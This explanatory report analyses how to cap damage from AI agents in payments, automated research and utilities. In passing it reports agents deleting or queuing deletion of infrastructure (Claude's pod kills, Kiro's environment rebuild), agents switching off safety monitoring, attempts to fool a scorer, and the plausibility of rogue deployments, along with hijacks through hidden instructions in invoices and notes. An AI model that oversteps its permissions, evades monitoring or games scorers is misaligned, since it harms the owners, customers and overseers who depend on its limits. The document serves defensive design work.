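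An economic argument goes further than either response. Card companies have never eliminated fraud, and they treat it as a cost of doing business. The Nilson Report, a trade publication, puts worldwide losses at about 7 cents per $100 spent on cards. Card limits cap each loss, fees cover the average, and companies can insure against unusually bad years. People also fall for fake shops and mistype account numbers, so an imperfect agent can still be an improvement.

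On this argument, 7 cents per $100 is a useful benchmark. If all purchases are the same size, that equals losing the full value of about one purchase in 1,400. Suppose one agent purchase in 20 involves a hostile page, and one attack in 500 succeeds. The agent then loses one purchase in 10,000, or 1 cent per $100, which a bank could cover from its fees.

Liability rules would determine who has a reason to reduce losses. A merchant that ignores the price limit in a mandate should pay for the resulting loss. If the agent's developer has to pay for hijacks, it gains from making its model harder to hijack. An insurer can charge less for an agent with a low cap, or refuse to cover one without a cap. Refusing to use agents may also have a downside, since both card companies describe AI as important for detecting fraud.

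The argument is convincing for card purchases, where losses are small and a system for sharing them exists. It is weaker for wallets because no merchant or issuer shares the loss, though an owner can still cap the balance and treat the whole amount as a possible loss. It is weaker still for large bank transfers, because pricing relies on averaging many small losses and a firm may make only a few transfers of that size. In all of these cases, the argument also depends on losses being mostly independent.

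### When many agents fail together

Suppose an insurer covers a million shopping agents, each with a $500 monthly cap and a one in 10,000 chance of being hijacked in any month. If the hijacks are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 hijacks a month, costing $50,000. More than 150 in a month would be extremely unlikely, so $75,000 would almost always cover the claims.

Now suppose all the agents run on the same model and have the same weakness. Each month there is a one in 10,000 chance that an attacker finds it and hijacks all of them. The average cost is still $50,000 a month, but in the month of the attack the insurer owes $500 million. The insurer could not tell the two groups of agents apart from years of claims, because both could look equally safe until that month.

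Real agents probably fall between these extremes, since owners give them different tools and tasks. But the FSB warned in October 2025 that financial firms may come to depend on a few AI suppliers, according to PYMNTS's *FSB and BIS Warn Financial Authorities About Potential Risks of AI*. The defences can share weaknesses too. Mastercard warns that if companies use similar models to detect fraud, criminals can exploit the same blind spots at all of them. MSP Advisory's *Response to Consultation* criticises the FSB's draft for considering this problem in trading but overlooking it in the controls meant to catch errors.

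The Global Financial Markets Association, which represents large financial firms, lists the possibility that many models fail together during market stress among the risks still to be evaluated (GFMA, 2026). It also mentions herding, where similar models make similar investment decisions. It wants authorities to treat dependence on a few AI providers as a problem for the whole financial system, because a single bank has little bargaining power over them.

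Limits on individual agents do not solve this, but limits on the total they can send to one recipient can help. A card network could hold back payments once agents had sent a newly registered merchant $50,000 in an hour. If an attacker then hijacked all million agents and told them to pay one fake shop, the shop would receive $50,000 instead of $500 million. The attacker would need thousands of shops to get the rest, which would take time and attract attention. No central company can impose such a limit on a blockchain, although a large wallet provider could impose one on its own customers.

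Herding, in which many agents make the same trade at once, is harder to contain because each owner may have wanted the trade. If thousands of agents sell the same shares, the price can collapse even if every agent stays within its limits. Exchanges can halt trading when prices move too far, which gives people time to investigate but does not restore the sellers' losses.

### Knight Capital and the limits on trading

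A software mistake at one firm can do great damage even if no other firm makes the same mistake. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a large American stock trading firm, lost about $440 million in roughly 45 minutes. The software involved did not use AI.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, later reported that Knight had installed new code on only seven of its eight trading servers. The eighth still had an old program, and a setting in the new system accidentally switched it on. The old program could not detect when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more. Knight's system made more than four million trades from 212 customer orders.

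People were available to intervene but did not understand the problem quickly enough. The system had sent 97 emails mentioning an error before the market opened, and nobody acted on them. Staff then removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made those servers run the old program too. Exchanges cancelled the trades in only a few of the stocks, and Knight needed a rescue from outside investors within days.

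The US already had a rule against this kind of loss, the SEC's market access rule of 2010, which requires brokers to check orders before they reach an exchange. The broker's system must reject any order that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, or whose price or size looks like a mistake. The broker must control these checks itself, so a trading program cannot raise its own limit, and neither could an agent in its place.

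Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected the limit to anything that would stop the orders. Knight's positions grew to several billion dollars. If the system had enforced the limit, a 10 per cent fall in prices would have cost Knight about $200,000. The SEC found that Knight had broken the market access rule and fined it $12 million in 2013.

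Knight's failure is good evidence for automatic limits because people were too slow to help. It also shows that a limit gives no protection if it is only written in a policy. The rule also has gaps for agents, since it covers orders to stock exchanges and similar markets but not bank transfers or most payments from cryptocurrency wallets. Knight's faulty program repeated a single error, but an agent that reaches a limit may look for another way to finish its task, perhaps through a second account, so the limit has to cover every account the agent can use.

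### What the Financial Stability Board recommends

The FSB's guidance applies to financial firms of all kinds, but it is not binding. For agents that carry out transactions, the June draft suggested:

- approval by a person, or by two separate parties, for any transaction above a set value;
- a person between the agent and the payment system;
- a record of every transaction the agent makes.

It also recommended a way to shut an agent down, and checks on whether reviewers were approving everything the agent proposed.

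GFMA supported most of the draft but opposed any wording that would require human oversight in every case. It argued that for low-risk work, automatic controls and alerts may be effective and easier to sustain than manual reviews that add nothing. It wanted firms to judge human oversight by whether it works, not by whether a review step exists. It also called for monitoring after deployment, because an agent's capabilities may change after a firm has approved it.

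The draft suggested that firms adapt their staff controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees". GFMA asked the FSB to drop the comparison and focus on whether a firm can trace an agent's actions and hold someone accountable for them.

The FSB published its final version on 15 October 2026. According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, the guidance on agents is stricter than the draft. The FSB calls more intensive human oversight critical for higher-risk uses, and tells firms to set clear risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a person for approval. It also removed the "synthetic employees" comparison and says firms should instead recognise that "AI agents do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

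PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) also quotes a warning that an agent's abilities can change when it gets new tools or prompts. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes a test from the final report, conducted at a large life insurance company. Testers manipulated agents into trying to access systems without permission, and one agent tried to delete data files.

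Dropping the comparison between agents and employees was sensible. Some controls on employees do suit agents, such as spending limits and a rule that whoever requests a payment cannot also approve it. But an employer also relies on employees working at human speed and fearing dismissal or prosecution, and neither restrains an agent. An agent is also more likely than an accountant to obey an instruction hidden in an invoice.

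If a firm requires approval only for payments above $10,000, a hijacked agent could make 500 payments of $9,900 and move almost $5 million without asking anyone. The firm can prevent this by also requiring approval once the day's total passes a set limit. It also helps to require approval for payments to new recipients and for changes to a supplier's bank details. The payment system, not the agent, should apply these rules.

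With such triggers, a firm could let an agent pay its suppliers from the $20 million account without a person approving each payment. The bank would accept transfers only to suppliers on a list that the agent cannot edit, and would stop at a total of $200,000 a day. The treasurer would have to approve any new supplier or larger total. A hijacked agent could still pay a genuine supplier twice, but the firm could probably get that money back. An attacker who tricked the treasurer into adding a false supplier could steal $200,000 a day until someone noticed.

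## Agents that do research on their own

A research institute cannot refuse false results the way a bank can refuse payments above a set amount, because nobody knows in advance which results are false. The damage from research agents also can't be added up in one unit, since an agent might delete data or leave a flaw in the next AI model.

### How far autonomous research has come

The most detailed figures come from AI companies' own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update from 18 November 2026, estimates how often its agents complete tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent.

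Agents' success rates varied widely by type of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 35 per cent for launching them and 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users. If a project needed all three and the successes were independent, agents would finish about 7 per cent of such projects unaided. OpenAI also warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, which could explain part of the rise, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026).

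A newer experiment, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), measured people working with agents. Participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains an existing model further, and METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result in about 4.4 hours.

Agents are weaker where the work calls for judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on work done at the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee.

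However, an agent does not need good judgement to do damage. For example, an agent that fails at most of its research tasks can still delete a colleague's data.

| Possible damage | What can limit it | How the limit can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Lost computing work or data | Saved copies and a spending cap | The agent can delete the copies too |
| Wrong or tampered results | A check that the agent cannot influence | The check shares the agent's mistake |
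| A physical or biological hazard | Restrictions on materials and equipment | Someone makes a dangerous design without screening it |
| Changes to the training of later models | Human approval, and tests that the agent cannot edit | The flaw does not show up in the tests |

### Deleted training jobs

An agent at Anthropic came close to causing the first kind of damage. During a long session, Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods, which are small groups of containers on a computer cluster. It also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs, the chips used to train AI models. Anthropic reported in August that auto mode's classifier flagged the commands before they ran. The company mentioned no attacker, so Claude apparently overreached.

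The classifier prevented the loss, but it sometimes misses dangerous commands, so it did not limit how large the loss could have been. That limit depends on checkpoints, the copies of a model that a training job saves as it runs. Suppose the jobs used 500 GPUs that rent for $3 an hour each. If the last checkpoint was two hours old, the company would have to repeat $3,000 of computing. If the jobs had run for two weeks and the agent could also delete the checkpoints, the loss would be about $500,000.

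An agent that launches experiments needs permission to stop its own jobs but rarely anyone else's, so limiting the permission to its own jobs would reduce the loss further.

Agents can also waste computing time. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October at list prices, and the heaviest-using tenth each used at least $23,000 a day. A daily quota limits how much a stuck or hijacked agent can use overnight. Experimental data need more protection than computing time, because some measurements cannot be repeated. The original data should be kept in storage where the agent can add files but not change or delete them.

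### Wrong results that others rely on

People may build on a wrong result for months before anyone notices the mistake, which can start with a simple download. Anthropic describes a test in which researchers asked several agents to fetch genetic sequences from NCBI Virus, a public database that virologists use for surveillance and designing diagnostic tests. Even the strongest models were not accurate enough to build reliable datasets. Accuracy rose to nearly 100 per cent when the researchers gave the agents an ordinary program for fetching the data.

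Agents can check one another's work, within limits. According to the Russian news article *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026), nearly 1,000 agents from 35 laboratories produced 936 studies on the platform alphaXiv between August and November 2026. The agents reran each other's code on the original data, found errors not visible in the manuscripts, and publicly withdrew mistaken claims. People chose the general research directions and set the budgets.

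Two AI judges then compared 202 of these studies with recent papers by people, with authorship hidden. They gave the agents' work 9.02 out of 10 for experimental rigour, against 7.00 for the human papers, but rated the human papers slightly higher for novelty and importance. The rigour scores would be more convincing if human judges had given them, since AI judges may overlook the same mistakes as the agents.

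Rerunning the code has a similar weakness. It exposes a faulty calculation but reproduces any error that comes from the original dataset. Checking a random sample of studies helps estimate how common errors are, but it leaves most of them in place. If 5 per cent of the 936 studies (about 47) were wrong, a careful review of 100 chosen at random would find about five of them.

Separating a research agent from whatever measures its success makes tampering harder. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were trying to fool a scorer, and a research agent with access to its own test data could fool one far more easily. The owner can keep the test data and scoring program on another machine and let the agent submit only its answers.

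A reviewing agent is a weaker safeguard. R&D World reports that Claude Science, Anthropic's research software, has one that checks citations and calculations before the user sees the results. It may catch many mistakes, but like the agent it checks, it runs on Anthropic's models. OpenAI found that scientists who use coding agents now spend more time deciding how to measure correctness and whether a program is ready for release.

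### Why mathematical proofs are different

In mathematics, an owner can give an agent almost complete freedom and still reject every wrong answer. The agent writes its proof in a formal language, and ordinary proof-checking software such as Lean uses fixed rules to check that each step follows from the previous ones. The result doesn't depend on how the agent found the proof or how confident it sounds.

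In July 2024 Google DeepMind announced that AlphaProof, a system that writes its proofs in Lean, had solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The company's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that some solutions took up to three days. Even if the system had produced thousands of false proofs in that time, they would have wasted only computing time. Lean verified the final proofs, and two mathematicians, Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, scored them under the contest's rules.

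A correct proof checker rejects a false proof every time, so an agent can't get one through by trying repeatedly, as it can with a classifier. A bug in the checker could let a false proof through, so for an important result it is worth running a second checker written by different people.

Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians think it means, since an agent could prove an easier theorem that looks similar. The agent also must not be able to edit the checker or add assumptions.

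The checker limits only one kind of damage. An agent searching for a proof could still break out of its sandbox or delete files, so it needs the usual restrictions. A correct result can also be dangerous. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that in December 2026 the US government and several large technology companies urged a rapid move to new forms of encryption after recent advances in cryptography. A proof checker could confirm that a method of breaking encryption works, but it couldn't stop criminals from using it.

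### From a database to a laboratory

Biology has no equivalent of Lean, so a promising result on a computer still needs an experiment. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes a search in which the company's scientists gave only high-level direction. About 950 agents spent 21 hours going through a database of DNA sequences. They found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and picked out 20 leads.

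One lead was an unfamiliar arrangement of genes, found in viruses that infect bacteria, that resembles the CRISPR system used in gene editing. Anthropic's scientists then made the system in their laboratory and confirmed that it produces short pieces of RNA. Nobody yet knows what it does, although Financial Express ran the headline *Claude discovers new gene-editing tool in 21 hours*.

The search itself could do little harm. If all 20 leads had been worthless, the scientists would have wasted some weeks in the laboratory. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that people run all the experiments and that the laboratory handles no pathogens that can infect humans. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not rule out letting Claude operate the equipment later, with safeguards.

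Agents that design new molecules pose a greater risk than agents that search a database, but a designed molecule can't do harm until someone makes it. In one project, Claude designed small proteins to attach to 15 targets and succeeded with 14. Two outside firms made and tested the proteins, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*. Such firms can screen orders for known hazards, but a new hazard might not match anything on their lists.

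An automated laboratory removes some of these pauses. In the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, robots mix powders, heat them in furnaces and analyse the products with X-rays, while software chooses what to try next. In 2023 its developers reported making 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Outside chemists re-examined the data and argued in 2024 that none of the compounds was new, and they blamed the error partly on unreliable automated X-ray analysis. The robots had apparently worked safely but produced wrong results.

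Language-model agents have also run laboratory equipment. *Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (Boiko et al., 2023) describes Coscientist, an agent that planned chemical reactions and wrote the commands for a robot that measures out liquids. People carried the sample plates between machines. People seem to supervise such work closely, judging by the low autonomy score for moving reactive chemicals in Anthropic's study of tool calls.

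The owner of an automated laboratory can set physical limits that hold whatever the agent does. A furnace can have a separate cut-out that switches it off above a certain temperature. The owner can also limit how many chemicals the robot can reach. Ten chemicals form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, few enough for a chemist to check for dangerous reactions beforehand, while 100 chemicals form 4,950 pairs and more than 160,000 groups of three. Keeping only a few grams of each chemical within the robot's reach limits the harm from any combination the chemist missed.

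Keeping quantities small offers much less protection in biology, because an organism can multiply after it escapes. The safest limit is to keep dangerous organisms out of the building, as Anthropic does with human pathogens. Paperwork can also be hazardous, and Eric Kauderer-Abrams, who leads Anthropic's life sciences work, has advised customers not to let Claude write clinical trials and deal with the US drug regulator on its own.

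### Agents that help build their successors

The fourth kind of damage has no obvious limit. Suppose an agent prepares training data and removes many examples in which a model admits to being unsure. The model trained on that data becomes overconfident, and its developer uses it to check the training data for its successor. By the time someone notices, the flaw may have reached millions of users. Keeping the older model helps only if someone realises they need to go back to it.

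Agents already contribute to this work, though mostly as assistants. METR had about 11 weeks of access to internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times and its judgement that AI probably accounts for most of the speed-up.

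Outsiders cannot fully check this estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions as a way to avoid giving other developers a roadmap. In his statement, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he also noted METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training by itself.

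AI agents may be starting to contribute research ideas at OpenAI. Infobae reports that the researchers responsible for the first stage of training credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, they described developing ideas in conversation with the company's coding agent, and one researcher credited the agent with key insights.

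According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), people still set the company's research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system, and the company now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. But by mid-August its agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every workday by a person. No one can read all of that work closely, and researchers who approve changes all day will probably tire as other reviewers do. Human approval is more likely to work if it covers only the few changes that enter a main training run.

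An agent might also avoid the approval step. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises an assessment of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The assessment found that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge. Two of OpenAI's coding agents switched off safety monitoring in October, so the approval step needs protection from the agents it covers.

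### Whether to speed this research up

OpenAI's main argument for automated research is that the same agents could work on safety. An automated researcher could look for ways to align later models, defend against dangerous agents and help secure critical infrastructure. Cheaper research could also benefit people outside the AI industry. Amodei told the UN Security Council that he soon expects profound progress against long-standing diseases.

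Both companies nevertheless want the industry to slow down. In September Amodei called for slower improvement in models' abilities so that safety measures could catch up. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. OpenAI admits it does not know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement, in which AI drives the development of its own successors. Mowshowitz goes further and wants the laboratories to stop.

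METR's findings somewhat support the case for caution. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR also saw no clear bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, though it was not confident about this.

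Ramez Naam thinks the danger is further off. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues that data from OpenAI and Google show agents handling much shorter tasks at work than benchmarks and forecasts imply, and that the gap is growing. If he is right, developers have more time to build reliable checks, but current agents are no safer around a training cluster.

Agents may speed up safety research less than they speed up other work. They do best on tasks that a computer can score, such as making a program run faster, but safety research often requires someone to decide what to measure. METR's staff found no useful ideas in the tests that models proposed. Automation could therefore leave safety research further behind, even though it is supposed to help it catch up. OpenAI has partly compensated with human effort, and its documented work on safety and alignment rose 77 per cent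 between January and September.

Limiting one model may do little to slow a company's research as a whole. After the July attack, OpenAI paused one type of training on its newest models for two weeks. In August it restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons. In the workloads it studied, the computing power used by Astra models fell by 59 per cent in a week, but other models took up about 85 per cent of what this freed.

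A company could instead separate experiments from the training of models it intends to use. Agents could test ideas freely on small models in an isolated cluster, with a fixed budget and no access to the main training system. Before anything moved to the main system, someone would have to repeat the experiment with data and scoring code the agents could not change, and a named researcher would then have to approve the move. This would slow the final step, but most of the agents' work could continue at full speed.

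## Agents in critical infrastructure

A burst water main cannot be undone the way a developer can replace a flawed new model with the old one, so the limits on a water company's agents have to prevent the damage.

### Office computers and operational technology

A utility's office computers handle email, bills and maintenance records. Its operational technology is the computers that monitor and control physical equipment, such as pumps, turbines and the breakers that disconnect power lines. If an attacker wipes the billing records, customers get their bills late but still have water. A false command to the pumps could cut off the supply or burst a pipe. An attack on the office computers can also interrupt service. In 2021, the American fuel company Colonial Pipeline shut down its pipeline after ransomware infected its office computers.

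In December 2025, the US cyber security agency CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate and seven partner agencies published *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*. The guidance uses a standard model of an industrial network, with sensors and motors at the bottom, local controllers and control rooms above them, and business systems at the top. Companies typically use language models at the top and predictive models, which learn from measurements, further down.

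Language-model agents read work orders, manuals and messages, so an attacker could hijack them with instructions hidden in that text. Using them in critical infrastructure brings this weakness closer to the equipment. A predictive model that reads only pressures and temperatures can be wrong, and a faulty sensor can mislead it, but nobody can hijack it this way.

How much this matters depends on how the two networks are connected. CISA and its partners prefer designs in which the operational technology sends data out and the AI system has no standing access back in. If the link stays one-way, a hijacked agent in the office network can leak data or give bad advice, but it cannot send a command to a pump.

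### Four roles for an agent

| Role | Example at a water company | What a hijacked agent could do |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise alarms | Reduces 300 alarms to the five that seem urgent | Leave out the one that matters |
| Propose settings | Recommends a pressure, which an operator enters | Talk the operator into a harmful setting |
| Change settings within limits | Adjusts the pressure itself, in a range that other equipment enforces | Choose the worst setting in the range at the worst time |
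| Control equipment directly | Opens valves and starts pumps | Anything the equipment can physically do |

Even the first role can contribute to a disaster. On 14 August 2003 the alarm software in an Ohio utility's control room failed, and the operators did not realise it for more than an hour. Power lines were failing during that time, and the blackout that followed left about 50 million people in the United States and Canada without power. An agent that left out an important alarm could mislead operators in the same way, so they still need to see the original alarms.

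### What utilities have tried

Several recent projects keep people between the AI and the equipment. Duke Energy, a large American utility, uses agents from Amazon Web Services (AWS) in studies of how new power plants would affect the grid. According to T&D World's *AWS, Duke Energy Use AI Agents to Accelerate Interconnection Studies*, AWS says the agents have cut data preparation from about two weeks to hours. Conventional software still runs the physics simulations, and engineers make the final decisions. A mistake could distort a plan, but engineers have time to find it before construction begins.

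Two water utilities near Washington, WSSC Water and Prince William Water, plan to use AI to turn data from their treatment plants into real-time guidance for operators. Wastewater Digest's *Stantec to lead WRF project applying AI to wastewater operations* describes the 31-month project.

The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, is working with AWS on tools to help grid operators during storms and attacks, and will test them in its own control centre. AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads* explains that the tools combine machine learning with knowledge of physics because language models used on their own can invent facts. A researcher at the laboratory says the aim is to "augment human oversight".

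Some water treatment systems already adjust chemical doses themselves in real time, in scenarios that the operators define, according to the equipment maker Xylem in Gadget's *Water management needs AI*. This is the third role in the table, although such a system need not contain a language model.

Agents may move closer to the equipment. In July 2026 the US Department of Energy announced 278 AI research projects. POWER's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* reports that one of them is a "Scalable Agentic Grid Engine" for local distribution networks.

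Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, quotes an expert who says most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it did and why. Without a record of this, a utility cannot tell whether a bad recommendation came from a hijack, a broken sensor or the model's own mistake. It also has little evidence to justify giving the system more authority.

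### The outages at Amazon

In cloud computing, an agent has reportedly changed live infrastructure. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that errors involving Amazon's own AI tools had led to at least two outages at AWS. In the main one, summarised in The Standard's *Amazons cloud unit hit was hit by least two outages*, engineers let Kiro, the company's coding agent, change a system that customers used in mid-December 2025. Kiro reportedly decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* adds that, according to the Financial Times, the AI tools had an operator's permissions and nobody had to review their changes.

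Amazon blamed user error, in this case a role with misconfigured access, and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. By its account, the outage affected one service, which shows customers their cloud costs, in one of 39 regions. It called the report of a second AWS outage "entirely false". It also began requiring peer review for access to production systems.

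Amazon did not address whether Kiro had chosen to delete the environment, so both accounts of the December outage could be largely true. As at PocketOS, the agent may have made a bad choice and had enough access to carry it out. Amazon restored the service, but an agent with equally broad permissions at an electrical substation might cause damage that nobody could repair in 13 hours.

In a later incident, an agent only gave advice. In March, Amazon responded to reports that AI had caused outages on its shopping site. Fortune (2026) quotes the company as saying that in one case an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon acknowledged that its systems had let the engineer's mistake affect more than it should have. A utility that lets an agent propose settings therefore needs to limit what its operators can enter, as well as what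 the agent can do.

### Why direct control has no ceiling

An agent with direct control can do whatever the equipment allows, and some of the damage, including any deaths, is permanent. In 2007, researchers at Idaho National Laboratory destroyed a large diesel generator by using ordinary commands to open and close its breakers at the wrong moments. A utility that loses a large transformer may wait more than a year for a replacement.

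The damage can also spread through the network. When one power line fails, its load shifts to other lines, which may then overload. In 2003, the loss of a key line in Ohio led to a blackout across the region in about seven minutes. CISA and its partners warn that AI could increase the risk of such cascading failures by linking actions more tightly.

Many sites can also fail at once if they use the same agent. Grid operators normally keep enough capacity in reserve to survive the sudden loss of their largest power station. Suppose a grid has 1,500 megawatts in reserve and its largest station produces 1,200. Ten smaller stations, producing 400 megawatts each, all use the same agent. The reserve can cover the loss of any one of them, but if a flaw in the agent shuts down all ten, the grid loses 4,000 megawatts, more than twice its reserve.

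Equipment makers are building AI into their devices, some of which need an internet connection. One faulty update could therefore reach many utilities on the same day.

### The case for letting machines act

Infrastructure already depends on machines that act without human approval. A protective relay measures the current in a power line and, if it detects a fault, trips a breaker to disconnect the line, often within about a tenth of a second. Generators automatically adjust their output within seconds to keep the grid's frequency near its target (60 hertz in North America). If a person had to approve each of these actions, equipment would burn out and blackouts would be far more common.

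AI could extend these benefits. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* describes a model of one bitterly cold week in Europe. In the model, AI that adjusted heating and cooling in commercial and industrial buildings more than doubled energy reserves and cut average costs by about 10 per cent. Computers can also consider far more possibilities than people can. Hendrik Hamann of Brookhaven National Laboratory, quoted in POWER, says operators face billions of plausible scenarios and analyse only a few. In a storm, waiting for an overloaded operator to act could cause an outage that a machine would have prevented.

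This is a good argument for automation, but engineers can work out in advance what a relay will do, which they can't do for a language model. A simple relay might disconnect a line whenever the current stays above 1,000 amperes for half a second. Engineers can calculate the current for each type of fault, check that the nearest relay will act first, and feed in test currents to confirm it. Some relays still disconnected lines in 2003 that were overloaded but had no fault, which helped the blackout spread. Investigators could trace those actions to particular settings and recommend changes.

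A language model has no short rule that engineers could check in this way, and it may respond differently to the same alarm each time. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026) note in *AI Sandboxes* that learned models are hard to verify with methods designed for controllers that engineers can specify mathematically. Simulations can reveal failures, but they do not establish that a system is safe in reality. They give the example of a robot that passes a large set of simulated tests and then makes unsafe contact with a real object, because the simulated gripper and clock were too perfect.

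Testing one agent alone can also miss problems that arise between operators. In thousands of power grid simulations, RAND researchers found that overall performance began to decline as more operators got AI. Operators without AI struggled to make sense of unexpected moves by those who had it.

Speed is also a weaker argument for language models than for automation in general. An agent that takes several seconds to choose an action cannot replace a relay. It could help with decisions that take half an hour, but a person usually has time to approve those. An autonomous agent would be most useful in emergencies like the seven minutes in 2003, which are too fast for a control room and too complicated for a relay. Such emergencies are rare, so there is little data for training or testing the agent, and RAND warns that AI could make erratic decisions in them.

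### A water network with a separate safety system

An owner can combine an agent with simple protection that engineers can analyse. Suppose an agent proposes a new pressure for one district of a water network every 15 minutes, using demand forecasts and maintenance notes. A separate controller, which runs a few lines of fixed code, accepts only settings between 3 and 6 bar and changes the pressure by at most 0.1 bar a minute. A mechanical relief valve opens at 7 bar even if both computers fail. The agent cannot change these limits.

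If an attacker hides an instruction in a maintenance note and the agent requests 12 bar, the controller rejects the request. An increase from 3 bar to 6 takes 30 minutes, which gives the operators a chance to notice. As long as the protection works, the agent cannot burst pipes that can withstand 7 bar, no matter how often someone hijacks it.

But the attacker can still use any setting in the permitted range. Leakage rises roughly in proportion to pressure, so keeping the district at 6 bar all night instead of 3 would about double the water it loses. Low pressure may be more dangerous. Water loses about 1 bar for every 10 metres it climbs, so 3 bar at the pumps leaves only 0.5 bar for houses 25 metres higher up, and firefighters there might not get enough water. The agent could also swing the pressure up and down repeatedly, which can weaken pipes. A full cycle takes an hour at the permitted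 speed, so it could complete 24 a day.

More rules would help. For example, the controller could limit the number of changes per day and raise the minimum pressure during a fire. But an engineer has to foresee each problem, and a narrower pressure range leaves the agent less room to save water and energy. Rules for one district also would not stop an agent from raising the pressure in 40 districts at once and draining a reservoir they share. If the agent also controlled the chlorine, the chlorine level would need its own limit.

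An operator who reviews each proposal could prevent some of this harm, but the worst case would stay the same.

The safety system also has to be separate from the agent. If the agent can alter the pressure sensor's readings, the controller will be checking false numbers against its range. In 2017 attackers got into the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The controllers shut the plant down, apparently because of a mistake in the attackers' software.

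### What the December 2025 guidance recommends

CISA and its partners accept AI in operational technology, but they say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" there. They also want owners to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, partly because a problem can escalate before operators know about it. They advise owners to consider whether an established technology would do the job before choosing AI.

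For systems that an owner does install, the recommendations include:

- tests away from the live system, eventually with real hardware, before any trial in production;
- a return to ordinary automation or manual control if the AI's output falls below set thresholds;
- logs that distinguish the AI's actions from those of people and other machines;
- contracts that let the operator switch off AI features in equipment it buys.

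Manual control is a useful fallback only if the staff still know how to use it. The agencies warn that people who rely heavily on AI may lose those skills. If a plant needs manual control once in five years, it could be that nobody on the shift has ever used it, so the owner has to schedule regular practice.

The guidance is voluntary and allows for agents that change settings within limits. This makes it more permissive than the AI Now Institute's advice against agents in critical infrastructure, and than the six agencies' basic rule of May 2026, which restricts agents to low-risk tasks.

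### What European law will require

The European Union's AI Act will make some precautions compulsory. It classes AI systems as high-risk if they serve as safety components in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, because a failure could endanger lives on a large scale (Recital 55). Providers of high-risk systems will have to manage the risks, keep logs and make human oversight possible, among other duties.

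These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which the European Parliament and Council adopted in July 2026, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure. A system in service by then is exempt unless its design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

The regulation also changed the definition of a safety component. AI now counts as one if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI that only improves performance or convenience does not count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

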